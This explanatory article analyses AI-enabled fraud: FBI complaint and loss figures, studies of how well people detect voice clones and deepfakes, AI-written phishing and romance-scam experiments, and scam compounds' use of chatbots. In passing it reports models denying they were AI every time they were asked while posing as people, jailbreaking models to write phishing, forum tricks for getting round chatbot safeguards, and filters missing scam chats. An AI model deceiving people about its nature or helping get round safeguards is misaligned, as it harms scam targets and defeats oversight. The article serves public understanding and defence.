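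The FBI says that IC3 never contacts people directly, has no social media accounts and never asks for payment to recover money. Knowing this would expose both versions of the scam. But FBI employees from a local field office may contact a victim if they need more information. An impostor can open a call with the same words as a real agent, so the victim has to ring the field office to check the caller is real.

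### Bosses and job applicants

An employee who gets a payment request from the chief executive may feel the same pressure to obey as someone who gets a call from the police. The request may not seem unusual either, because paying invoices is part of the job. In business email compromise (BEC), according to the FBI, criminals can use chatbots to write official-sounding emails in a chief executive's name, and voice cloning to ask for a transfer by phone. Cloning is useful here because employees often know what their boss sounds like.

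The FBI received 135 AI-related complaints of business email compromise (BEC) in 2025, about 0.5% of all BEC complaints. They accounted for $30.3 million of the $3.05 billion in BEC losses, or about 1%. The FBI notes that not all BEC tactics involve AI.

In August 2025, people about to complete a home purchase wired more than $449,000 after receiving an email that appeared to come from their lawyers. The FBI had the money frozen, and its account of the case doesn't mention AI. SAN's *Can law enforcement catch up to AI scams?* describes a cruder attempt, in which a cybersecurity professor received a message supposedly from her boss. She noticed that it came from a Yahoo address instead of a university account, which better grammar from a chatbot wouldn't have hidden.

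Criminals also pose as applicants in job interviews. The FBI describes online interviews in which the lips of the person on camera don't quite match the voice, or a cough is out of sync with the video. It attributes these mismatches to voice spoofing or "potentially" voice deepfakes.

Alongside this description, the FBI reports losses of almost $13 million from 691 AI-related complaints about employment fraud. The figure probably has little to do with false applicants, whose victims are companies. The FBI defines employment fraud as a crime against someone who believes they have a legitimate job and who loses money or launders it for the criminals.

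Complaints involving cryptocurrency account for 79% of all employment fraud losses, AI-related or not. This also fits fake jobs in which the worker has to pay, since it's hard to see why a company would send cryptocurrency to a job applicant. If the losses come from fake jobs, that would also explain why the FBI says false interviews don't seem to cause significant losses but reports nearly $13 million in losses in the next sentence.

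The best-documented false employees work for North Korea. The FBI says the country has reportedly sent out thousands of people to get remote IT jobs under false pretences and earn money for its weapons programme, and that some have used their access to steal data. IC3 identified dozens of victim companies from complaints. The annual report doesn't specify whether these workers used AI. A company that got working software for the salary it paid may not think to report the wages as a loss.

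## Can people recognise a cloned voice or a fake video?

A fake voice or video can seem human, pass for a particular person, or get someone to do what the criminal wants. An experiment that tests one of these doesn't show whether a fake can do the others. A cloned voice may sound perfectly human but not much like the person it copies, and people sometimes do what a voice asks even when they know it is artificial.

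Ron O'Brien, a communications executive from the Boston area, had a half-hour phone interview for a job in 2025. He told AARP that he realised the interviewer was a bot, kept listening for mistakes and heard none. He carried on with the application and became suspicious only when the supposed company set up a video chat and offered him the job within days. Recognising the bot had not alerted him to the scam, perhaps because a real employer might use one too.

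### Chance and bias

In most experiments, participants hear or watch a clip and judge whether it is real or AI-generated. If half the clips are fake, someone who guesses will be right about 50% of the time, which is the chance level.

In a test with 50 real clips and 50 fakes, a trusting listener who called every clip real would score 50% overall. So would a suspicious listener who called every clip fake, even if neither could hear any difference. On the fakes alone, the first would score 0% and the second 100%, but those scores would reflect only bias, meaning a preference for one answer.

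Suppose a third listener accepts 40 of the 50 real clips and catches 25 of the 50 fakes. This listener called 80% of the real clips real but only 50% of the fakes real, so they must be hearing some difference, even though their score on the fakes alone is no better than a coin toss. The gap between those two rates, here 30 percentage points, is a simple measure of how well someone can tell real from fake. It is zero for the other two listeners.

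Psychologists often use a related measure called d′ ("d-prime"). It equals z(H) − z(F), where H is the share of real clips a listener calls real, F is the share of fakes the listener calls real, and z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. For the third listener, d′ is 0.84 − 0 = 0.84. A d′ of zero means the listener can't tell real clips from fakes.

### Does a cloned voice sound human?

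Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, used a commercial ElevenLabs service to clone the voices of 220 Americans from two recordings of each person. They then played clips, half of them clones, one at a time to 300 people, who judged whether each voice was real or AI-generated. The listeners correctly identified 67.4% of the real voices and 60.8% of the clones. About a fifth of them did no better than chance on the clones.

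In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* (Lavan, Irvine and colleagues, 2025), listeners could barely tell cloned voices from human ones. Fifty people in Britain heard one sentence from each of 40 human voices and from clones of the same 40 speakers. They judged 62% of the human voices and 58% of the clones to be human. Their d′, a measure of how well they told the two apart, was 0.10, which the researchers could not distinguish from zero. A separate group of 50 did much better with generic AI voices, which don't copy a particular person. They judged 81% of the human voices to be human, but only 41% of the generic ones.

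Both teams used the same company's instant cloning tool, so the difference probably lies in the recordings. Lavan and colleagues made each clone from about four minutes of speech. Every voice read a sentence from a standard passage, and the researchers removed breaths, clicks and background noise from both real and cloned clips. Barrington and colleagues also used unscripted speech and kept more of the incidental sounds. Every listener correctly classified the same six clips, all of them real recordings with background noise, mouth clicks and "ums". In a follow-up with 30 people, median accuracy was 57% for scripted speech and 77% for unscripted speech, though the researchers could not fully separate the effect of scripting from that of clip length.

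A short, prepared sentence therefore seems easiest to fake. This helps distress scammers, because a caller posing as a kidnapper needs only a few words in the relative's voice. The supposed daughter in Deborah Del Mastro's call said little more than that.

*Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026) reports the largest listening test, an online game in which 1,768 people made 35,532 judgements about whether a recording was real or came from one of 138 AI systems. They caught 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in a 2021 version of the game, but accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1%. Müller and Choong conclude that people are no worse at hearing the flaws in AI speech but have come to distrust real recordings.

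Their figures don't quite support the first half of that conclusion. Listeners caught slightly fewer fakes than before and wrongly rejected more real speech. The gap between the two rates shrank from about 46 points to 35, which means listeners had become worse at telling real from fake. If they had only become more suspicious, they would have caught more fakes too. The two games used different fakes and at least partly different real recordings, so the comparison isn't a clean measure of change, but it is consistent with AI speech having improved. Fakes from commercial systems were the hardest to catch, at 61.3%.

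It's also unclear whether players already had this extra distrust before they started playing. In experiments by Lavan and colleagues, listeners judged the same 40 recordings of real people to be human 81% of the time when the fakes were generic AI voices, but 62% of the time when the fakes were clones. Hearing more convincing fakes in the same session may have been enough to make people doubt real voices.

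Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues (2026), in *Can You Tell It's AI?*, tested voices reading actual scam scripts about bank fraud, taxes, lotteries and prizes. Their 22 participants heard 16 clips and correctly judged whether the voice was human or AI only 37.5% of the time. The experiment used two human speakers and two generic AI voices, so the quirks of one voice could have skewed the result. The score is also hard to reconcile with the reported d′ of about zero, which normally corresponds to an accuracy near 50%.

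People can score below chance if they hear a difference between a real voice and its clone but mistake which is which. In Understanding AI's *I cloned my voice with AI*, a journalist describes an informal test in which at least two listeners got all 12 answers wrong. Someone guessing would do that about once in 4,096 attempts. One of these listeners mistook the journalist's real voice for the AI and thought it sounded like "a mopey person with a cold".

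### Does it pass for a particular person?

Barrington and colleagues asked a separate group of 304 people whether two clips came from the same speaker, without telling them that some voices might be AI. When both clips were real and came from one person, the median listener answered "same" every time. When one clip was a clone of the speaker in the other, the median listener still answered "same" 83% of the time. For real clips of two different people with similar voices, the median was 11%.

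Clones passed for the real speaker less often in *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026), a larger experiment with the voices of 100 public figures and 1,290 listeners. Listeners judged a clone and a real recording to be the same speaker in 59% of responses. For two genuine clips of one person, the figure was 69% when the clips came from different recordings and 91% when they came from the same one. Recording conditions clearly matter a great deal. The speakers in the experiment by Barrington and colleagues all recorded themselves through the same web application, which probably made their clips easier to match.

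These listeners accepted only 69% of the genuine matches, so a voice that sounds slightly wrong is not a reliable sign of a clone. A real voice changes with mood, illness and microphone, and Marilyn Crawford's decision to trust a grandson who sounded slightly different was therefore not absurd.

However, 78% of the judgements in Tang and Groh's study came from people who did not identify the speaker by name, whereas a grandmother knows her grandson's voice. There is good reason to think that knowing the speaker helps. Kanber, Lally and colleagues (2025) found, in *Representations of personally-familiar voices are better resolved in the brain*, that the brain represents such voices more distinctly. In *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices*, 47 people rated recordings and clones of their own voice and a friend's. They rated the clones lower than the recordings, or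 about the same, for trustworthiness, attractiveness and competence, whereas strangers tended to prefer the clones.

In *Known-Voice Cloning and the Limits of Personality Transfer for Character Design*, Kuch, van Lier and colleagues (2026) gave a virtual character the cloned voice of an online video creator and played it to 65 people who followed the creator's work. Those who commented on the likeness often recognised the voice and described how it differed from the original. However, they could see an animated character speaking, so nobody was trying to convince them they were hearing the creator.

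Knowing a voice well could also work in the scammer's favour. According to Tang and Groh, earlier research shows that listeners are less likely to mistake one speaker for two when they know the voice. A parent can recognise their child's voice through a cold, a bad line or tears, and may make the same allowances for a clone.

There is little direct evidence on which effect is stronger. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (Gohsen, Libera and colleagues, 2026) reviews 12 earlier studies, including one that cloned the voice of a professor whom the participants knew. They recognised the clone as fake only 37% of the time. Gohsen and colleagues describe this as well below chance, but the participants had five possible answers, one of them "no idea", so the result shouldn't be compared with 50%. The journalist's mother couldn't tell his clone from him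 either, but that was an informal test of one person.

### Fake videos and faces

In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) used seven recent video generators to make 2,420 clips, each showing one person speaking, for instance to a webcam or in a television studio. People caught 52.6% of the fakes they saw from this set, compared with 74.5% and 69.8% in two other recent deepfake collections.

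The subtitle, "We Cannot Tell Fake From Real Anymore", goes too far. The same viewers accepted 76% of the real videos, so they resemble the third listener in the example above. The share of real videos they called real was 29 points higher than the share of fakes they called real, which is about the same ability that Barrington and colleagues found for voices. The videos were silent and lasted five seconds, so viewers couldn't notice a strange voice or check it against the lips.

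How well people spot a fake can depend more on how it was made than on whether it is a video or a voice. In *Synthetic Realities* (2026), 87 people judged 18 real and 18 AI-generated clips of historical, film and nature scenes. They identified 79% of the fakes made by animating a still image, but only 43% of those made from a written description. The study used only six clips per technique, so a few poorly made ones could have changed these rates substantially.

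| Experiment | Type of fake | Real clips judged real | Fakes judged real | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lavan and colleagues | Voice clones | 62% | 58% | 4 |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic AI voices | 81% | 41% | 40 |
| Barrington and colleagues | Voice clones | 67% | 39% | 28 |
| Müller and Choong | 138 AI speech systems | 64% | 29% | 35 |
| Shykula and colleagues | Silent video of a person speaking | 76% | 47% | 29 |
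| *Synthetic Realities* | Video made from text | 64% | 57% | 7 |
| *Synthetic Realities* | Video made from a still image | 64% | 21% | 43 |

The gaps are calculated from the published rates. They all measure whether a clip seems real, and none shows whether viewers would believe that the person in it is a film star or a relative.

The best result for well-known faces comes from a 2024 experiment cited by Barrington and colleagues, in which people told real political speeches from fabricated ones with at least 80% accuracy. Those viewers knew the politicians and could judge the words as well as the picture. They did worse with sound alone.

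According to Müller and Choong, a 2024 meta-analysis that pooled 56 studies with 86,155 participants found a lower overall accuracy of 55.5% across all kinds of media, and 62% for audio. It predates the generators of 2026, and its averages combine good and bad fakes, so they are a weak guide to how well people can detect a particular fake.

Being good at spotting fake faces doesn't seem to help people spot fake voices. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026) tested 172 people on both, using still pictures and voices from Lavan and colleagues' experiments. Participants did better than chance on both, perhaps because they had first seen and heard labelled examples, but there was no sign that those who did well with faces also did well with voices. Their confidence matched their accuracy for faces but not for voices,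 which is another reason not to rely on a victim's certainty about a voice.

Outside the laboratory, fakes can fool people who know the person shown. David Amron, a surgeon in Beverly Hills, told AARP that some of his patients bought a $50 cream after a deepfake of him promoted it on Facebook. It isn't known how many other patients saw the video and ignored it.

### Older listeners and trained people

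Older people report some of the largest AI-related losses, but most of the experiments tested younger adults. Barrington and colleagues found no effect of age among listeners aged 18 to 77, but the listeners' average age was 35, so few can have been old. Müller and Choong found no trend either, but their age data stop at 49, and older players did worse in the 2021 version of their game. Ivory and colleagues excluded everyone over 30 to avoid the effects of hearing loss and ageing.

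*Impaired Prosodic Processing but Not Hearing Function* links older people's difficulty in recognising AI speech to how they process its melody and rhythm, so hearing loss may not be the main problem. In experiments described by AIP Publishing, volunteers consistently rated cloned voices easier to understand than human ones, and elderly volunteers did the same. An older person who struggles to follow phone calls might therefore understand a clone of their grandson's voice more easily than his real one.

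The experiments offer some support for Michael Machtinger's remark that training doesn't make people immune, though none of them tested police officers or bank staff. In the game run by Müller and Choong, people who gave themselves the top rating for computer skills scored about 4 points higher than everyone else. Scores rose by a similar amount with practice and immediate feedback, from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% for people who had played more than 15, and levelled off after about 20 rounds. Some of that rise may be because better players kept playing.

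Other training has helped even less. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, brief training changed how listeners' brains responded to AI speech but did not make them better able to tell it from real speech. Ivory and colleagues cite research on faces, where training made people more sceptical but no more accurate.

Forensic experts have an advantage because they can compare a suspicious recording with known ones. But *Detection of cloned voices in realistic forensic voice comparison scenarios* lists short recordings and poor sound as long-standing obstacles for them, and a frightened parent on the phone faces both.

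### The FBI's visual clues

*Deepfake Media Scams*, an infographic the FBI published with the American bankers' foundation in 2025, lists things to look for in a suspected deepfake. They include a blurry or distorted face, too much or too little blinking, hair or teeth that don't look real, strange shadows or lighting, sound that doesn't match the picture, and a flat or unnatural voice.

An obvious flaw of this kind is still a good reason to be suspicious. But people can be fooled when they check the list, find nothing wrong and relax. Viewers in the experiment by Shykula and colleagues accepted 47% of the fakes as real, even though their only task was to find them.

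The visual clues are also hard to judge in short or poor-quality videos. A person may blink only once or twice in a five-second clip, which is too little to go on. Teeth, hair and shadows are hard to examine on a phone, and compression or bad lighting can make a genuine video look odd. Mismatched lips are probably a more useful clue, since the FBI noticed them in fake job interviews, but a slow connection can also cause this on a real call. Shykula and colleagues used silent clips, so their study can't show how well this clue works now.

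The flat voice is the weakest clue on the list, as the "mopey" journalist found. In the experiment by Barrington and colleagues, both the best and the worst listeners used inflection most often as a cue. The worst relied more on breathing, and background noise didn't help. Participants in the study by Bhatti and colleagues listened for pauses, filler words and emotion, but the researchers had written "ums" and hesitations into the scripts, so the AI voices had them too.

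None of these experiments measured whether reading the FBI's list improves anyone's judgement. According to Ivory and colleagues, reminders and advice don't always help with faces. The infographic's other warnings, about urgency, secrecy and unexpected requests for money, apply however good the fake is.

### From a listening test to a frightening call

Fakes are in several ways easier to detect in a laboratory than at home. Participants in most of these tests know that some clips are fake, and often about half are. They can concentrate on the task, and players of Müller and Choong's game could replay a clip as often as they liked. Someone answering the phone at home expects a human being. A caller's story can also explain away anything that sounds wrong, as the question about panic attacks may have done for Del Mastro.

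Barrington and colleagues warn that less attentive people may be easier to fool. Gohsen and colleagues tested something similar with 30 people, who judged whether newsreaders were real or cloned while doing a simple memory task. The task didn't generally make them worse, and they did better when they watched news footage at the same time. But a memory task is a mild distraction, and we can learn very little from it about how a parent would judge a voice while believing that a cartel has their child.

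Other differences make the laboratory task harder than judging a real call. Most participants hear a stranger for a few seconds and can't reply. A parent can ask a question, notice that the story doesn't fit, or ring the child. Barrington and colleagues suggest asking a suspicious caller open-ended questions to prolong the conversation, since people did better with longer and unscripted speech. In a virtual kidnapping, the criminal can prevent this by letting the "child" speak only briefly.

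Farid, one of the researchers behind the 220 clones, suggested in 2023 that cloning software might also have trouble reproducing fear. His later experiment used ordinary answers and read sentences, so it doesn't show whether the software can now do this. The effect of a phone line is also unknown, because the large listening tests played audio files over the internet. A phone line probably hides flaws in a clone, but it also removes some of what makes a voice recognisable.

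*You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025) describes the experiment that most closely matches a real scam call. In each of seven pairs of relatives or friends, one person lent their voice for cloning and the other received a simulated scam call in that voice from a number they trusted. The researchers found the combination highly persuasive in getting people to do what the caller asked, and participants thought it would work especially well in a family emergency. The experiment had only 14 participants and no comparison call in a stranger's voice, so it can't separate the effect of the cloned voice from that of the trusted number.

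If cloned calls are rare, even people who match the better laboratory scores would raise far more false alarms than they would catch clones. Suppose 1,000 people get a call for help that sounds like a relative, and ten of the voices are cloned. If they do as well as the listeners tested by Barrington and colleagues, they would catch six of the ten clones but also mistake 323 of the 990 real relatives for fakes.

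## Are AI scams becoming more dangerous?

People who warn that AI scams are getting more dangerous rarely set out the whole argument. It goes roughly like this:

1. AI makes deception more convincing.
2. AI makes each attempt cheaper.
3. Criminals have adopted AI widely.
4. Defences are not keeping pace.
5. Losses from AI scams will therefore rise.

Total losses equal N × p × v, where N is the number of people criminals approach, p is the share who pay, and v is the average loss per payer. Cheaper attempts raise N and more convincing ones raise p. But if criminals approach twice as many people and growing wariness halves the share who pay, total losses stay the same.

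Losses from AI scams can also rise because existing scammers start using AI, even if nobody loses more money. If a gang that used to write its own messages switches to a chatbot and takes the same sums from the same victims, those losses now count as AI scams, but the total across all scams stays the same. AI makes scams more dangerous only if people lose more than they would have without it.

### Do people act on what AI writes?

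Many people can't tell a good fake voice or video from a real one, but a scammer also needs the target to do what they're asked. Researchers have mostly used text to test whether people comply.

The simplest tests use phishing emails, which try to get the reader to open a malicious link. For *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), Heiding, Schneier and colleagues sent test emails to 112 people. Between 30% and 44% clicked the links in emails written by the AI model GPT-4, compared with 19% to 28% for generic phishing emails and 69% to 79% for emails people wrote by hand using a set of rules called the V-Triad.

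A year later, AI had caught up with human experts. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024) reports a similar test on 101 people. The AI's emails and the human experts' emails each got 54% of their recipients to click, compared with 12% for the control emails. When a person improved the AI's emails, the rate rose only to 56%.

The AI caught up partly because the human writers scored lower in the later experiment, which also used different people and emails. The AI's lead over the ordinary emails is a better measure of its improvement, and it grew from between 11 and 16 percentage points to 42. But the AI only matched the experts, so a criminal who already wrote like an expert would have gained little from it, while one with poor English could have gained a lot.

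For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent 268 AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California. Twelve volunteers (11%) clicked on a link. The trial had no human-written emails for comparison, so it shows that AI-written phishing can work on older people, but not that it works better than phishing written by humans. The volunteers knew they had joined a study about emails, which may have made them more careful.

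People who click on a phishing link don't necessarily lose money. One of the twelve, a retired doctor aged 85, told the researchers that he had recently almost lost money in a real phishing scam, but his bank declined the transaction.

*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) tested something closer to a romance scam. For a week, 22 people messaged two partners on WhatsApp, spending at least 15 minutes a day on each. They believed both were human, but one was an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them and the human 18%, and participants reported trusting the AI more.

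Participants seem to have liked the AI's attentiveness. One called it "a very good listener", and participants sent it well over half of their messages. Some briefly suspected that it was a machine, but nearly all of them decided it wasn't. When it forgot someone's name, the person accepted its apology for being forgetful.

This result is striking but fragile. With 22 participants, the percentages amount to about ten people against four. Gressel and colleagues call the difference significant, but whether it passes the usual statistical test depends on how many people said yes to both partners. The human partner also recommended a puzzle game app, while the AI recommended a productivity app, which some people may simply have preferred.

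The human partners came from a university, had six hours of training and did the job as part of their normal work, so the experiment can't show that AI beats a practised criminal. It also can't show that people would hand over their savings as readily as they install a free app. But the AI agent ran on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o, which newer models have long overtaken, so the AI might well do better in a repeat.

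AI may give criminals a new ability to impersonate people on live video. In January 2024, according to the consultancy Deloitte, an employee of a Hong Kong firm sent fraudsters $25 million after a video call with deepfakes of the chief financial officer and other colleagues. That is nearly as much as all the AI-related losses from business email compromise in the FBI's 2025 figures. But we can't tell from one successful scam how many such calls fail.

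The quality of the content may not decide whether a scam works. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a political influence campaign in which some AI-written social media posts drew tens of thousands of views while others from the same batch drew almost none. In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the company's investigators thought targeted advertising explained much of its success. OpenAI has an interest in playing down its product's role, but even a well-written message has to reach the right person to work.

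### The cost of an attempt

A scam is worth attempting when p × v is greater than the cost of approaching one person. If the average victim loses $1,000 and each approach costs $1 in labour, the scam breaks even when one person in 1,000 pays. If AI cuts the cost to 10 cents, it breaks even at one in 10,000. Criminals can then afford to approach people they would once have ignored as too sceptical or too poor. Heiding and colleagues made this argument in 2023, before AI emails were as effective as expert ones.

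Bob Sullivan, who hosts an AARP podcast about scams, made a more dramatic claim, which The Independent repeated in June. He said that a couple of years ago a person might have met one or two AI-generated scams a year, whereas call centres now send "tens of thousands of scam messages per minute". These figures can't show growth because the first is the number one person receives and the second is the number criminals send. Bulk email also cost very little before chatbots.

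AI could save more labour in scams that take weeks of conversation. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked inside scam compounds in Southeast Asia, most of them survivors of trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff made first contact with targets or built their trust, mostly by typing from scripts. The researchers present this as the share of scam labour that AI could readily take over. The figure comes from a single division, but other insiders described the same arrangement.

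Insiders said that cost was the main barrier to gangs replacing trafficked workers with AI, because the workers were still cheaper than automated access to an AI company's models. That may change as AI prices fall and police raids make it riskier to keep large numbers of captive workers in one building.

Gangs that replaced their typists with AI would still face limits on growth. Once a target trusts the invented friend, the low-level worker passes the target to a senior worker, who takes the money. Insiders said this stage was too important to leave to software. A gang whose AI produced twice as many trusting targets would need more senior workers and more capacity to launder the money.

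Sending more scam messages may also make people harder to deceive. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) reports complaints on cybercrime forums from people in the romance scam business that automated messages had made targets suspicious. Some said they were losing lonely customers to ordinary chatbots. Others had gone back to slower, more personal conversations and charged more for them. Fraudsters may be wrong about why their income is falling, but these complaints are what we would expect if a rise in the number of messages were making each one less likely to succeed.

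### What criminals use AI for

AI companies publish the most detailed cases. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the criminals the company banned that year were mostly adding AI to their existing methods rather than building new operations around it.

The Indonesian romance scam went further than most in its use of AI. Men who followed an advert for a dating service first talked to an AI chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist. Human staff later took over, using ChatGPT to write and translate messages, and pressed the men to pay for a series of "tasks" before they could meet anyone. OpenAI thought the gang was probably defrauding hundreds of people a month. In another case from the same report, criminals posed as lawyers who could recover money lost to fraud, and one of their websites imitated IC3's. They used ChatGPT mostly for translation.

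A third network, probably based around the Cambodian town of Poipet, ran investment, romance, gambling and fake police scams. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the network's members asked ChatGPT for invented identities, translations, forged documents and images of a fake trading platform. They also used it for office work, including records of employees' debts and fines that suggest forced labour. Their messages suggested that they had targeted hundreds of people, some of whom had lost thousands of dollars, but OpenAI couldn't verify the losses.

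Other companies describe similar activity. Anthropic (2025) included a romance scam bot among its case studies. According to the article *‘Vibe-hacking’ is now a top AI threat*, the bot ran on the messaging app Telegram, had more than 10,000 monthly users, and helped people with weak English write warm messages to targets in the United States, Japan and Korea. In February 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described attackers becoming more productive, including at manipulating victims. By May, the group was describing a move towards "industrial-scale" use, though it was referring to attackers in general, including hackers.

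These reports show that scammers use chatbots, but they can't show how many do. Each company sees only its own products, catches only some of the misuse and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) mentions a network of fake dating apps, but says its cases "aren't typical misuse" and were picked because they were notable or new.

The interviews with people from the compounds come closer to measuring adoption. Gressel and colleagues began asking insiders about AI in late 2024, and all 34 they interviewed from then on said they used ChatGPT in their daily work. They used it to polish drafts, translate, and write replies based on the conversation so far. Face-swapping software for short video calls was also routine. Automated greetings and running several chats at once were still at the trial stage, and nobody described an AI that ran a whole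 scam. The researchers found their interviewees through charities, survivor networks and personal contacts, so this isn't a random sample, but such a unanimous result is unlikely to be due to chance.

Hughes, Collier and Thomas, who work with the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre, came to a much calmer conclusion, advising governments and companies "don't panic". They drew 97,895 AI-related discussions, dated November 2022 to December 2025, from a collection of more than 100 million posts on cybercrime forums and chat channels. They read about 3,200 of these discussions closely and later added material up to July 2026.

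Forum users were very interested in AI but had little success with it. Experienced programmers saved some time, while beginners mostly failed to produce anything that worked. AI had become popular in schemes that already depended on volume, such as spam websites, social media bots and some romance scams. AI coding assistants also became common on the forums in 2026, and many users then complained that they couldn't make money from what they had built.

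Users often discussed voice cloning but disagreed about how well it worked. One user claimed to answer messages in a cloned voice in real time and, in rare cases, to appear on video calls as a deepfake. But the researchers found no real discussion of successful voice or video fraud against businesses, and much of the talk about deepfakes concerned news stories.

The forum study and the interviews cover different criminals, so they disagree less than they seem to. Anyone can join the forums, but organised gangs have little need to discuss their methods in public, a limitation that Hughes and colleagues acknowledge. The compounds matter more for judging losses because they specialise in fake cryptocurrency investments, and investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

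Both kinds of evidence suggest that AI mostly speeds up writing and translation in a business that already had scripts, stolen photographs and very cheap labour. That can still do harm, because it exposes people whom bad translation used to protect. Insiders said ChatGPT let them write to people in Arabic, Cantonese, Spanish, Portuguese, French and Italian almost as well as native speakers. AI probably helps the gangs less with English-speaking Americans, whom they were already targeting.

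### Filters and other defences

Gressel and colleagues also tested three filters that AI developers can use to catch harmful messages. None of the filters correctly identified any of 250 invented conversations from the early, friendly stages of a romance scam. OpenAI's filter flagged 19% of them, but for the wrong reasons, such as labeling a teasing compliment as harassment. Meta's filter did well on cruder frauds, catching 98% of fake tax demands and 76% of overpayment scams.

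The romance conversations were a very hard test because nobody in them had yet asked for money, and a filter that flagged affection would also flag real couples. Even so, the result suggests that AI companies will struggle to spot these scams by checking one message at a time. When the researchers had models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic pose as a person, the models denied being AI every time they were asked.

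Other evidence suggests that safeguards do slow criminals down. Hughes and colleagues found that after late 2024, forum users struggled to get around the restrictions on mainstream chatbots, and the tricks they shared usually stopped working within about a week. They called the evidence for this compelling.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea* reports a more favourable comparison from OpenAI, which says people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times as often as criminals use it to run them. This compares uses rather than harm. One scammer's request may produce a message for hundreds of people, while one cautious user's question protects one person. OpenAI can also count only the scams it recognises, and it would miss friendly conversations like those in the filter test.

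### One year of data

The FBI has published AI-related losses only for 2025, so its figures cannot show a rise. Malwarebytes nevertheless wrote of "the rise in AI-powered scams" and explained what was driving it.

The FBI does have earlier figures for all internet crime. Losses reached $20.877 billion in 2025, up 26%, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Scammers stole $16.6 billion from victims last year* (2025) put the rise in 2024 at 33%, so losses grew more slowly in 2025, the year for which the FBI counted AI losses. The 2025 increase alone therefore doesn't show that AI drove losses up.

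In 2024, complaints fell slightly, to about 860,000, while the average loss per complaint rose by more than a third. In 2025, complaints rose by 17% and the average loss by only about 7%. These figures don't fit well with the idea that AI was helping scammers take much more money from each victim, though it could have been helping them reach more victims.

Reported AI-related losses are also too small to explain most of the increase. Total reported losses grew by about $4.3 billion in 2025, and the AI-related total was $893 million. Even if there had been no AI-related losses in 2024, the 2025 losses would account for only about a fifth of the growth. AI use that victims didn't notice or mention could account for more, but nobody has measured it.

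Keith Custer, an FBI agent in Baltimore, told the television station WMAR that losses had doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion in three years. He said some of the increase might be "new reporting", but he mainly blamed organised criminals who were now using AI. Doubling in three years means average growth of 26% a year, so growth in 2025 was ordinary by recent standards. Chatbots spread during those three years, which makes Custer's explanation plausible. But more than half of the losses in 2025 involved cryptocurrency, which is at least as good an explanation.

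The FTC's figures show much the same growth. People reported losing $15.9 billion to fraud in 2025, 28% more than in 2024, according to the House Financial Services Committee (2026). The committee adds that losses have risen by 1,800% since the FTC began tracking them in 1997, which works out at about 11% a year. Growth in 2025 was well above that average, so fraud, or the reporting of it, has sped up at some point, but these figures don't show whether that happened before or after chatbots arrived.

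An increase in reporting alone could raise the FBI's total considerably. The Consumer Federation of America estimates that the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 were only about 14% of the true total. If that share had risen to just under 18% in 2025, the FBI's total would have gone up by 26% with no increase in fraud. There is no evidence that reporting rose that much, but a change of about four percentage points would be easy to miss.

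### Jake Braun's prediction

Jake Braun, a cyber policy specialist at the University of Chicago, predicted that the FBI would never again see so few AI complaints. He was adapting a line he attributes to AI companies, that today's AI is the worst anyone will ever use. He told the Wall Street Journal that scammers are still working out what chatbots can do for them, and that their methods will probably get more sophisticated as the technology improves.

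Braun's prediction about the number of complaints is probably right, at least for the next few years. But that number depends not only on how many AI scams there are, but also on how often victims notice or suspect the AI, report the crime, and mention AI in the report. Each of these can become more common without any change in what the criminals do.

Only 2.2% of complaints mentioned AI in 2025. If that share doubled because people had read about voice cloning, the FBI would count about 44,700 AI-related complaints instead of 22,364, even if the number of scams had not changed. The June coverage could have this effect. Someone who would once have written that a stranger pretended to be their son may now write that the stranger used AI, whether or not that is true.

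Investment scams have the most room for this kind of growth. About 6% of complaints about them in 2025 mentioned AI. If the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed are typical, scammers already use AI to help write the messages in many of the other 94%. If every victim of an investment scam mentioned AI, the AI-related count for this crime would rise about seventeenfold. That won't happen, but greater awareness could, in principle, produce a larger increase than anyone has predicted.

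The prediction could also fail in the long run. Once everyone assumes that strangers' messages come from AI, victims may stop mentioning it in their reports, and the count could fall even as AI scams became more common.

The FBI could make the comparison fairer by searching the text of complaints from 2023 and 2024, which it presumably still has, for references to AI in the same way it did for 2025. That would show how quickly the references had grown, though not why. To separate awareness from real growth, someone would also need to survey the public, including people who never report anything, with the same questions every year.

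### The $40 billion forecast

Deloitte's Center for Financial Services forecast that AI fraud will cost $40 billion by 2027, though some coverage credits the forecast to the security company Vectra AI. Tech Brew's *Banks could lose billions to AI scammers, Deloitte predicts* reported the figure on 7 June 2024, two years before the FBI's AI figures made the news.

Deloitte wrote that generative AI "could enable" fraud losses in the United States to reach $40 billion in 2027, up from $12.3 billion in 2023. The wording is ambiguous, but the forecast is for fraud in general, since the 2023 figure is close to the total for all internet crime reported to the FBI that year, about $12.5 billion. Auto Finance News misread the forecast as "losses tied to gen AI" rising from $12.3 billion to $40 billion, which would make AI fraud in 2023 almost 14 times what the FBI counted two years later.

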